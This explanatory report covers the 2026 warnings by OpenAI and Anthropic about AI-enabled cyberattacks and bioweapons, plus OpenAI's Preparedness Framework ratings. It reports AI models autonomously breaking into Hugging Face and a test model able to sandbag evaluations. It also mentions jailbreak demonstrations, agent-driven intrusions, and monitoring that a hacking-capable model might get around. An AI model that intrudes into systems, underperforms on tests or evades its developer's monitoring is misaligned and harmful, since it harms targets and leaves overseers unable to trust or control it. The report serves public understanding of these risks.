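# The spring 2026 warnings by OpenAI and Anthropic to US officials about AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons

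## What do the warnings mean by an AI-enabled cyberattack or bioweapon?

In March and April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI told US officials that models they were about to release could make large cyberattacks more likely. Anthropic warned officials privately about a model called Mythos, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. OpenAI also warned about biological weapons. By late April, both companies had also given classified briefings to House Homeland Security Committee staff, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026).

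Mythos was a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The same general-purpose model can draft a letter, write software and answer questions about virology, so a company that makes its model better at programming has probably also made it better at hacking.

An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line (a text window for typing commands to a computer). Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent told to get a program running will type a command, read the error message and try something else, with little or no human help. Agents matter for security largely because they let attackers reach more targets. A criminal group has only so many skilled members, and each can work on only so many targets. Axios pointed out that with agents, attackers can expand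 simply by adding computing power, and one person can run campaigns that used to take a whole team.

### The stages of a cyberattack

Most cyberattacks follow similar stages. The attackers first collect information about an organisation and search its systems for weaknesses. They exploit one of those weaknesses to get control of a machine. That machine is rarely the one they were after, so they move through the network, gaining permissions and making sure they can get back in later. The harm usually comes last, when they steal data, lock files for a ransom or destroy systems. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with guidance from more than 100 experts, found that AI can now help at several of these stages.

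Some steps in a cyberattack never required rare skill. An intruder can get in with a stolen password, and underground markets sell ready-made attack tools. Finding unknown flaws, however, was slow, manual and expensive work for experts, according to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an analysis from the policy think tank IAPS. Turning a flaw into a sophisticated means of attack could take days or weeks more, and only the most skilled operators could get past several layers of defence. Once inside, human operators might spend weeks on a single campaign, much of it working out which routes through the network were useful.

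A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its owner does not allow. The flaw does no damage by itself. To take advantage of it, an attacker needs an exploit, which is working code or a procedure. The software's makers fix a vulnerability with a patch, a correction that every user then has to install. A zero-day is a vulnerability the makers do not know about, so no patch exists yet. The name refers to the zero days they have had to fix it.

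At best, whoever finds a flaw tells the makers privately, and they write a patch before anyone else notices. But publishing the patch also reveals the flaw to attackers, who can then try to exploit it before hospitals, water companies and offices update. According to IAPS, the average time from public disclosure of a vulnerability to confirmed exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025, and to 20 hours by April 2026. Those averages are based on 3,529 pairings of a vulnerability with an exploit, so they leave out flaws that nobody ever attacks. IAPS calls AI only a likely contributor to the fall.

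Repairs are much slower. IAPS cites a 2024 survey on operational technology, the systems that run physical equipment such as power grids and water plants. Only 15% of the organisations installed patches at least monthly. Nearly half blamed a lack of staff or expertise, and nearly half worried about having to stop operations.

Attackers are also short of time, because a zero-day loses value once somebody else finds the flaw and reports it. If AI makes flaws easy to find, a spy agency's stock of zero-days may become less useful. But defenders may face more patches than they can install, so a burst of discoveries could leave them worse off for a while, even if most of the people finding flaws mean well.

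"AI-enabled" covers a wide range of attacks. At the low end, a criminal has a chatbot polish a phishing email that tricks people into giving up their passwords. In a far more automated case, which Anthropic disclosed in late 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI agents for 80–90% of the work of attacking roughly 30 targets, and people stepped in only for critical decisions. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack in the real world. That was no longer true by July, when *OpenAI models autonomously hacked into different AI company* (Rowe, 2026) described how OpenAI models broke into the AI company Hugging Face by themselves. The spring warnings were about the upper end of this range, where agents do most of the work and can attack many targets at once.

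### Uplift and biological weapons

For biological weapons, the central idea is uplift, which means how much more a person can do with an AI model than with the other means available. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), where CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, counts web searches, published papers and community forums among those other means. A model therefore gives a would-be attacker almost no uplift by repeating what a library book contains, even if its answer looks alarming. It may give much more if it can work out why the attacker's experiment keeps failing.

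The danger depends partly on whether AI helps novices or experts. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) distinguishes people with minimal expertise, who might recreate a known biological threat, from highly skilled people, who might get help creating a weapon. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, describes the second danger more specifically, saying that AI could help experts make something more novel. Helping novices increases the number of people who could attempt an attack, though with pathogens that doctors already know and can sometimes treat or vaccinate against, while the far smaller group of experts might produce something for which no test or treatment is ready. OpenAI's High danger level in biology concerns novices. Which group gains more from AI is still debated, according to Bengio and colleagues.

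Making a weapon takes more than advice. Someone also has to obtain equipment and regulated materials, then carry out long procedures that easily go wrong. Part of the skill is what researchers call tacit knowledge, which people usually gain only by doing the work. One of OpenAI's models beat 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology procedures, but a high score on written questions about laboratory problems doesn't mean the model's user can do much in a laboratory.

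Laws and treaties prevent researchers from testing this directly by having volunteers try to build a weapon, so they use stand-in tasks. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of this kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. ("LLM" stands for large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots.) For eight weeks in summer 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience access to a fully equipped laboratory and set them tasks that together model the making of a virus. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of the day. The participants received no training other than safety instruction and a session on using AI.

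Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core sequence of tasks, as did five of the 76 without it. The models ran without their safety filters, so the filters cannot explain the result. The AI group tended to get further before getting stuck. When the researchers pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, but the plausible range, 0.74 to 2.62, includes no benefit. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

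Because so few participants finished, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect, and it used older models than the ones behind the 2026 warnings. It is better evidence that laboratory skill is an obstacle than that AI will never help with it. The gap between people with and without AI is much wider for work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on eight sets of questions and programming tasks that involved no laboratory work. Those with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) interprets this result as a sign that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

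It is unclear how long the laboratory barrier will last. Some critics think researchers overrate tacit knowledge, because current models can already guide users accurately through demanding procedures. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) partly agrees. A weapon needs every step to succeed, so a single step that a novice cannot manage stops the project. The paper grants that such steps still exist, but argues that these barriers are weakening and that anyone reassured by them has to keep checking whether they still hold.

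### Dual use and safeguards

The abilities in the warnings are dual use, meaning they can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. Searching for software flaws involves much the same work whether the goal is to patch them or to break in. Companies already pay specialists to attack their networks and report what they find, a practice called penetration testing, and AI could make it affordable for organisations that now go without. In biology, the reasoning that helps to design a vaccine could also help someone develop a weapon. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) lists earlier detection of threats and new countermeasures among the benefits of AI. Software defences can be distributed faster than biological ones. A patch can go out to millions of machines over the internet, even if their owners are slow to install it, while a vaccine needs trials and factories.

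Dual use also makes it hard to decide what a model should refuse. If it refuses every request that looks like hacking, it also refuses legitimate requests from people who defend networks, while attackers can switch to a model that anyone can download and run privately.

Safeguards are measures that limit misuse, such as trained refusals, filters, monitoring and checks on users. In 2025, OpenAI described how its safeguards for biology work. It trains its models to refuse plainly harmful requests and to answer ambiguous ones from the general public in broad terms, without step-by-step detail. Separate monitoring software blocks answers that look unsafe, and human reviewers examine some cases. OpenAI can then suspend the account or, in serious cases, notify law enforcement.

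A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to prevent. In April 2026, members of the House Homeland Security Committee attended a demonstration of jailbroken models. The demonstration, which was separate from the Anthropic and OpenAI briefings, covered ways to use the models in a school shooting or a bombing. "These models are very powerful," Representative August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, told reporters afterwards, according to Axios. Users may not need a jailbreak for models that anyone can download, because they can remove many of the safeguards themselves.

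A system card is the report a company publishes with a model, describing the model's tests and safeguards. It is often the most detailed public account of what the model can do, but the company that writes it also sells the model. IAPS noted in its analysis of Mythos that most evaluations of AI models' hacking abilities still relied mainly on what developers reported.

Two government bodies also do some testing. The US body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It grew out of the US AI Safety Institute, whose reform NIST announced in June 2025 (NIST, 2025). CAISI tests models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, under voluntary agreements with companies. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed such agreements in May 2026, according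 to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*.

CAISI has since changed its name. In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "superintelligence" instead of "AI". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that the order still confuses them. NIST describes the body's duties under its new name in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. CAISSI's methods are still being developed. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), NIST asked the public in late November to comment on a draft guide to measuring uplift.

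The British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*. It tests models partly on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model or a person attempts an attack from start to finish. One of its ranges imitates a company's network, and a complete attack on it takes 32 steps.

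## What did OpenAI and Anthropic tell officials, and when?

Some of the warnings are easy to check because the companies published them or an executive gave them in an interview. The private warnings are harder to check because most of what the public knows about them comes from the news site Axios, which often relied on unnamed sources. This account starts in 2025, when OpenAI issued two public warnings that closely resemble the later ones.

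### OpenAI's public warnings in 2025

On June 18, 2025, OpenAI announced in a public blog post, not a message to officials, that it expected upcoming models to reach the High level in biology. High is the lower of two danger levels in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for rating dangerous capabilities and deciding which safeguards they require. OpenAI wrote that it was already working with CAISI and UK AISI and would host government researchers at a biodefence summit in July. It also admitted that its tests depend on assumptions about how someone would make a weapon. Those assumptions are hard to check, so the tests cannot firmly predict real-world misuse.

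Two OpenAI executives gave more detail under their own names in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, expected some successors of the company's o3 model to reach High. He worried mainly about amateurs copying threats that experts already understood, and said that AI was not yet creating completely new ones. He added that safeguards that caught 99% of harmful uses would not be enough, because the company needed near perfection. Chris Lehane, the policy chief, said OpenAI wanted to work more with the US national laboratories and the rest of the government, and that such capable models made it more important for the United States to lead the building of AI around the world.

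The second warning, on December 10, 2025, was about hacking. OpenAI gave its report to Axios first. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, OpenAI would plan and test as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. It had already rated ChatGPT Agent, released in July, as High in biology, as it had forecast. OpenAI's evidence on hacking included scores on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which players break into deliberately flawed systems to find hidden text. GPT-5 scored 27% in August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November.

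OpenAI wrote that its models might develop zero-day exploits that work remotely against well-defended systems, or help with complex intrusions into companies and industrial sites, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Warns New Models Pose ‘High’ Cybersecurity Risk* (2025). OpenAI's Fouad Matin sounded calmer in an interview with Axios. He was most concerned that models could now work for long periods, which makes brute-force attacks (those that rely on repeated attempts) possible, but he thought any defended network would catch them fairly easily. OpenAI did not say when the first model with a High rating in cybersecurity would arrive.

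### The leak of Anthropic's draft

It arrived in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, according to *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026). The March 26 Fortune article was mainly about Anthropic, which had left a draft blog post about an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, in a data store that anyone could search.

The material was exposed because Anthropic's publishing software made every uploaded file public unless somebody changed the setting (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*). Fortune asked Alexandre Pauwels, a security researcher at the University of Cambridge, to examine the material. He found close to 3,000 files that Anthropic had not published on its news or research pages, many of them unused images and logos. Anthropic closed the data store after Fortune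 contacted it, blamed human error, and said that its own AI tools were not involved.

In the draft, Anthropic called Mythos "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". It expected Mythos to be followed by other models that "can exploit vulnerabilities in ways that far outpace the efforts of defenders", so it planned to let organisations that defend software use Mythos first. The draft already had headings and a publication date, so Anthropic was probably going to publish much of this anyway, and the leak mainly took away its control over the timing.

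An Anthropic spokesperson, whom Fortune did not name, confirmed that the model existed and called it "a step change". The spokesperson also mentioned advances in cybersecurity and said the company was being deliberate about the release. The statements Fortune printed were much milder than the draft and did not include its prediction about defenders falling behind. The stronger language was Anthropic's, but at this point the company described it as belonging to "early drafts".

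### The private warnings about Mythos

Three days later, on March 29, Axios reported in a column that Anthropic was privately warning top government officials that Mythos "makes large-scale cyberattacks much more likely in 2026". Later accounts of these warnings draw on the column, which is thinly sourced. Axios credited unnamed "top AI and government officials". It did not say which officials Anthropic had warned or when, and it did not quote anything Anthropic had told them. "Much more likely" could therefore be Anthropic's own phrase or a reporter's summary of a longer and more careful conversation.

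In the same column, Axios reported a prediction that a large-scale attack could come within the year, attributing it to one unnamed source who knew about the coming models, not to Anthropic. Axios also listed OpenAI among the companies about to release models with strong hacking abilities, but described a private warning only from Anthropic.

As others repeated the story, they made its claims stronger. In early April, Daily Caller News Foundation's *Big Tech knows new AI models ripe for cyberattacks* (2026) described "large-scale" attacks as "massive". On April 10, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*, credited Axios with reporting that Anthropic had warned officials at least a month earlier, although the Axios column gave no date. Anthropic had no embarrassing story to manage until the leak. If it approached officials only afterwards, the warnings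 could have been partly an effort to explain a model that people had just read about. The published reports do not show whether Anthropic first approached officials before or after the leak.

Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also questioned technology executives on a call about the security of AI models and how to respond to cyberattacks. The call took place a week before Anthropic announced Mythos, according to Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026), which relayed a CNBC report. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's, Sam Altman, joined the call, as did the heads of Alphabet, Microsoft and two security companies. Anthropic declined to comment.

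TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* describes what seems to be the same call, but adds Elon Musk to the list and places the call in April. TheWrap reports that Vance had become more worried after a White House briefing on Mythos. If that order of events is right, the White House had heard about the model before the public announcement, and at least one warning had an effect, whoever gave it.

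### Altman's interview and Anthropic's announcement

On April 6, Axios (2026) published a half-hour interview with Altman, timed to policy proposals that OpenAI released the same day. The interview is the best-documented of OpenAI's spring warnings because it quotes a named speaker directly, but Altman was speaking to the public rather than to officials.

Axios wrote, in paraphrase, that Altman considered cyberattacks and biological attacks the two most immediate threats. On whether new models could enable what Axios called a "world-shaking" cyberattack in 2026, he said, "I think that's totally possible." He also expected "significant threats we have to mitigate from cyber" within the next year.

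Altman's comments on biology went further than OpenAI had gone in June 2025. He predicted that AI would help cure a number of diseases. Axios also summarised his concern that terrorist groups could use models to try to create novel pathogens, and quoted him as saying this was "no longer a theoretical thing, or it's not going to be for much longer". Ten months earlier, Heidecke had said that completely new threats were not yet the problem. Altman may have meant that the technology had advanced since then, or he may have been speaking more loosely. It is hard to tell, because in the published remarks he did not name a model or cite a test. Axios disclosed that it has a licensing and technology agreement with OpenAI and that OpenAI helps fund some of its local newsrooms, and said that it keeps its editorial independence.

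The next day, April 7, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the version of the model that it would give only to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that Anthropic had been in "ongoing discussions with US government officials" about the model's abilities in both attack and defence. It does not name an agency, give a date or describe the discussions as warnings. The same public announcement did warn that without safeguards, such abilities could make cyberattacks of every kind more frequent and more destructive, and that the abilities would soon spread beyond companies committed to using them safely.

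Anthropic was more specific with the technology newsletter Platformer, saying that before the announcement it had briefed senior officials on what Mythos could do, including people at CAISI and at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect federal networks and critical infrastructure. Platformer attributed this account to Anthropic alone and could not tell whether the government had accepted the company's offer to help evaluate the model. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* discloses that the author's fiancé works at Anthropic.

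In mid-April, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark confirmed the company's contact with the government, saying "absolutely, we talked to them about Mythos," Cyber Daily reported. He said the government had to know about such models and promised to discuss the next ones too. At the time, Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over limits on military use of its models.

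The White House confirmed that Amodei met Trump administration officials on April 17 and called the conversation "productive and constructive", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). By then the administration wanted wider access to Mythos. In describing the meeting, the White House mentioned opportunities to work together and the challenges of AI, and Anthropic mentioned its commitment to working with the government, but neither mentioned a specific warning.

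### The Washington briefings of late April

OpenAI's contacts with the government that month began with its April 14 announcement of GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer requests from people doing defensive security work. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it was preparing for "increasingly more capable models" over the following months. OpenAI had thus said publicly that stronger models were coming, though it framed the announcement around helping defenders.

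A week later, OpenAI demonstrated the model in Washington to about 50 people who work on cyber defence across the federal government, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Begins Briefing Governments on Cybersecurity Capabilities* gives the date as Tuesday, April 21. Most of the guests handled day-to-day security tasks. An unnamed source said agencies that wanted the model had to go through the same vetting as commercial customers.

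Axios did name the OpenAI speakers. Lehane, by then the company's chief global affairs officer, argued that its approach to access would let organisations such as local water utilities use advanced AI tools. OpenAI was offering one version widely with strong safeguards, and a more permissive one to approved defenders. Sasha Baker, its head of national security policy, hoped to work with departments on their most important uses and to set up ways to share information about threats. None of these remarks resembled the prediction Axios had attributed to Anthropic in March. As reported, the event was more a product demonstration than a warning, even if the product was a response to the danger.

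OpenAI was also helping state governments get access. It began briefing members of the Five Eyes the same week. The Five Eyes is the intelligence-sharing partnership of the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Reuters could not independently verify the Axios report, and OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

OpenAI and Anthropic briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee in separate classified sessions on Thursday, April 23, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5. An unnamed committee aide told Axios about the sessions and said they covered recent developments in frontier models and what they meant for the security of critical infrastructure. The sessions also touched on a White House memo that accused China of large-scale efforts to copy American models through distillation, which means training one model on the answers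 of another.

Both companies, as well as the aide, said the briefings took place. OpenAI said it had held several that week with House and Senate committees, and another with the White House. An Anthropic spokesperson described the company's session as part of its regular contact with congressional staff about what its models can do and how that affects national security. Axios, by contrast, called the meetings among the first between lawmakers and the AI companies about the cyber threats from the new models.

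### Did OpenAI warn lawmakers about bioweapons in April 2026?

No report from April 2026 appears to document OpenAI warning lawmakers that its coming models could make biological attacks more likely, as well as cyberattacks. A stronger version of the story dates such a warning to that month. The closest report is the Axios article on the House briefings, in which neither the aide nor the companies mentioned biology. As Axios described it, the separate jailbreak demonstration for committee members did not involve biology either.

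The record supports two parts of the claim separately. OpenAI briefed congressional committees in April, and the available descriptions concern cybersecurity. Altman also warned about biological attacks in April, but in an interview 17 days before the House briefing. Someone could easily merge the two. OpenAI staff may also have raised biology in a closed meeting without anyone reporting it.

Coverage of the June 2025 warning adds to the confusion because it sometimes circulates with a later date. eWeek's *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons* was published on June 20, 2025, though its headline would also have fit April 2026. The details usually show which warning an article covers. If OpenAI is expecting successors of o3 to reach High, or a biodefence summit is planned for July, the article is about the 2025 warning.

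In June 2026, Altman, Amodei and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, joined dozens of experts in signing an open letter to Congress about biological weapons, according to *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The signatories saw "a real possibility" that AI would erode the knowledge barriers that have kept these weapons out of the wrong hands. They asked Congress to require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen for dangerous orders and keep sales records. The letter is much better evidence than any account of the April briefings because its wording and signatures are public, but it came too late to be the warning in the story.

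### What the closed briefings leave unknown

No transcript, slides or written summary of the private conversations has become public. Nobody has published a list of the officials Anthropic warned in March, and it is unclear whether the company gave them a probability, a scenario or only a general concern. Platformer named two agencies but did not describe what Anthropic told each of them or whether they agreed.

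What OpenAI told officials privately is even less clear, because no published account attributes a specific forecast to its briefings. The company confirmed that it briefed the White House, but Axios did not report who attended or what they discussed. It is also unknown whether OpenAI showed the House staff any test results for GPT-5.5. The Axios article on that day's briefings mentions only GPT-5.4-Cyber.

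## How does OpenAI decide that a model is dangerous?

In 2025, OpenAI forecast that its models would reach High, a term from its Preparedness Framework. The company first published these rules in December 2023 and issued a second version on April 15, 2025. It used the definitions in that version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for its ratings from ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

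In May 2026 OpenAI added a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) wrote that the older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. The company announced a rewrite in August 2026, after finding that Astra might be more dangerous than any model it had rated before.

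### Which risks OpenAI tracks

The Preparedness Framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An attack that closes a hospital for a week falls far below that threshold. OpenAI says it addresses lesser harms through other safety measures.

OpenAI tracks a risk closely only if it sees a plausible way for AI to cause severe harm and has tests that can measure the relevant capability. The harm must also be new, meaning that people could not have caused it at the same scale and cost with the tools of about 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

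Three kinds of capability met these conditions in 2025: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. AI self-improvement is a model's ability to speed up AI research, including work on its own successors. OpenAI also uses its biology tests to rate chemistry, because it considers biological threats potentially more severe.

The 2025 version dropped persuasion, which OpenAI said did not fit its definition of severe harm and which it now handles through its usage rules. OpenAI also stopped rating nuclear and radiological capabilities, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It now tracks them as research topics without assigning a level. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI was downgrading or excluding key risks. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* covers harmful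 manipulation, which is closely related to persuasion.

### What High and Critical mean

OpenAI rates a model High if it significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical if it creates a new kind of danger with "no ready precedent". The definitions and requirements for biology and cybersecurity are roughly as follows.

| | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| High | Gives novices meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, so that they can create known threats | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" |
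| Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, when connected to equipment, completes the making of a regulated or new biological threat without human help | Finds zero-days and writes working exploits of every severity for many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal |
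| What High requires during development | Security controls that protect the model from theft and tampering | The same controls, plus safeguards against the model's own harmful actions before large-scale use inside OpenAI |
| What High requires before release | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards against misuse |
| What Critical requires | Safeguards during development as well as before release, and a halt to development until OpenAI has specified what would be adequate | The same |

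In biology, a "novice" is anyone with a basic technical background in the field, not a complete beginner. The baseline for comparison is 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so OpenAI cannot lower a model's rating by pointing out that a rival's chatbot already gives the same help. "Known" threats are those that experts already understand.

A model reaches Critical under the Framework if an expert could use it to make something comparable to a new agent in the class that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ranks as most dangerous. OpenAI thinks such an agent could kill millions. A model could also reach Critical if it could run laboratory equipment through the whole process with no expert involved.

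In April 2026, Sam Altman said he worried that terrorist groups could use AI to try to create novel pathogens. Under these definitions, that threat is closer to Critical than to High. OpenAI did not rate even Astra, released five months later, as Critical in biology.

A "hardened" system has added defences and no easy ways in. The Framework does not define how much hardening is "reasonable" or how many systems count as "many". "Operationally relevant" presumably refers to flaws that matter in a real attack, not ones planted for an exercise. An agent that could run familiar attacks on ordinary company networks from start to finish might therefore be High. To be Critical, it would have to beat stronger defences with zero-days or new methods. The spring warnings about large-scale attacks mostly fit High, because attackers can do enormous damage by repeating known methods against many targets.

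OpenAI can try to meet the misuse requirement by showing that the model resists jailbreaks, that monitoring would stop an attacker in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. The cyber category has an extra requirement for internal use because a model that is good at hacking might get around OpenAI's own restrictions and monitoring. That could leave the company unable to track the other dangers.

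### From test scores to a decision

OpenAI begins with automated tests, and for each one it chooses in advance a score that would suggest a model has reached a given level of capability. It tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, using the best tools available, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. It treats the results as a lower bound, since users may later find better ways to draw out the same abilities. If the scores leave too much doubt, OpenAI can ask for what it calls deep dives, which include attempts at misuse by experts, laboratory studies and outside evaluations.

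The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from across the company. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold by weighing the quality of the tests along with the scores, so a high score does not automatically put a model over the threshold. It also reviews the planned safeguards, estimates how much risk would remain, and recommends whether to release the model.

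The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. That person can accept the remaining risk and can decide without the group's participation. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members to one-year terms. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course.

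### Ratings given as a precaution

Tests often can't establish whether a model has reached a capability level. When OpenAI cannot rule out that a model is High, it treats the model as High and applies the same safeguards as it would if tests had confirmed that level. The Framework doesn't state this rule explicitly, but the rule is consistent with OpenAI's view that test scores are a lower bound on a model's capabilities. The Framework does commit OpenAI to start working on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal decision.

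In biology, for example, Astra passed OpenAI's preset mark on three of the four tests for High. But the company suspected that two of those three had become too easy to be informative, and Astra passed one of them only because OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI concluded that it should "precautionarily" treat the model as High, and added that further laboratory studies might change that conclusion.

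A precautionary rating means that the tests could not rule out a capability, which can happen because the model is strong or because the tests are too easy. It is therefore weaker evidence than a finding that the model has the capability. Citing a High rating in biology as proof that a model can help novices make a weapon claims more than OpenAI did. The rule is still a sensible safety policy, since missing safeguards could contribute to a disaster, which is worse than the inconvenience that unnecessary safeguards mostly cause.

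A score below a threshold is somewhat less reassuring if a model can sandbag, meaning deliberately do worse on a test than it could, without being detected. OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra could do this when testers pushed it to. That does not show that Astra sandbagged on its own.

In July 2025, ChatGPT Agent became the first model with a High rating in biology. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and the GPT-5.6 family followed. That August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had assessed its previous models as High, not Critical, in cybersecurity, though it named only GPT-5.6 Sol. By OpenAI's account, then, the models it was about to release during the spring warnings were no higher in cybersecurity than the level it had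 announced in February.

### How Astra became the first Critical model

On the night of August 6, 2026, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its unreleased model Astra, and it announced this the next day. A White House official said the company had voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios thought this might be the first time a frontier AI company had committed to delaying one of its own models because of cyber risks.

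OpenAI had already paused some training for a different reason, the Hugging Face break-in in July. It stopped reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, on its latest models for two weeks. The pause covered some of Astra's training, although Astra had no part in the break-in.

After its August 7 conclusion, OpenAI added restrictions specific to Astra. It paused internal work with the model if that work did not yet meet stricter security rules, while smaller-scale work that met them continued. The rules included isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access, and stronger protection for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need to copy it). OpenAI also began to monitor every use of Astra as an agent, including during training.

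As of August 18, OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, and a significant number of other jobs remained paused. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new monitoring system that aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of flagging worrying behaviour. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to stop the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use.

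OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. Four days later, *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra met the Critical threshold, which the company had previously been unable to rule out. In tests led by OpenAI's own experts, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working exploits. The rating was therefore based on demonstrated capability, unlike the model's biology rating, which was precautionary.

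Irregular, a security company that also tested the model, found more mixed evidence. It saw the model attack browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases with zero-days, but observed no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This may be compatible with OpenAI's result, because the two companies could have used different targets or meant different things by "hardened". The Framework never defines that word, although the rating depends heavily on it.

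OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Its final ratings were Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and below High in AI self-improvement. The Framework allows OpenAI to release a Critical model because a rating describes what the model could do, while the release decision depends on the risk that remains after safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient.

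The release came 27 days after the first announcement. OpenAI had not published an earlier release date, so it is hard to say how much of that was delay. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got the model first, and paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers were due to get it within days. OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers and planned to give approved defenders access later.

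OpenAI warned that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. It acknowledged that the limits would stop some agencies and businesses from fixing flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

It is less clear whether OpenAI met its own requirement to halt development. Under the Framework, OpenAI must halt until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, but the detailed examples in the appendix are for the High standard. OpenAI introduced new controls and paused the work that fell short of them. The company arguably complied if those controls counted as the Critical standard; otherwise, it should have stopped all work on Astra. Outsiders cannot easily settle this, because OpenAI decides what the standard is.

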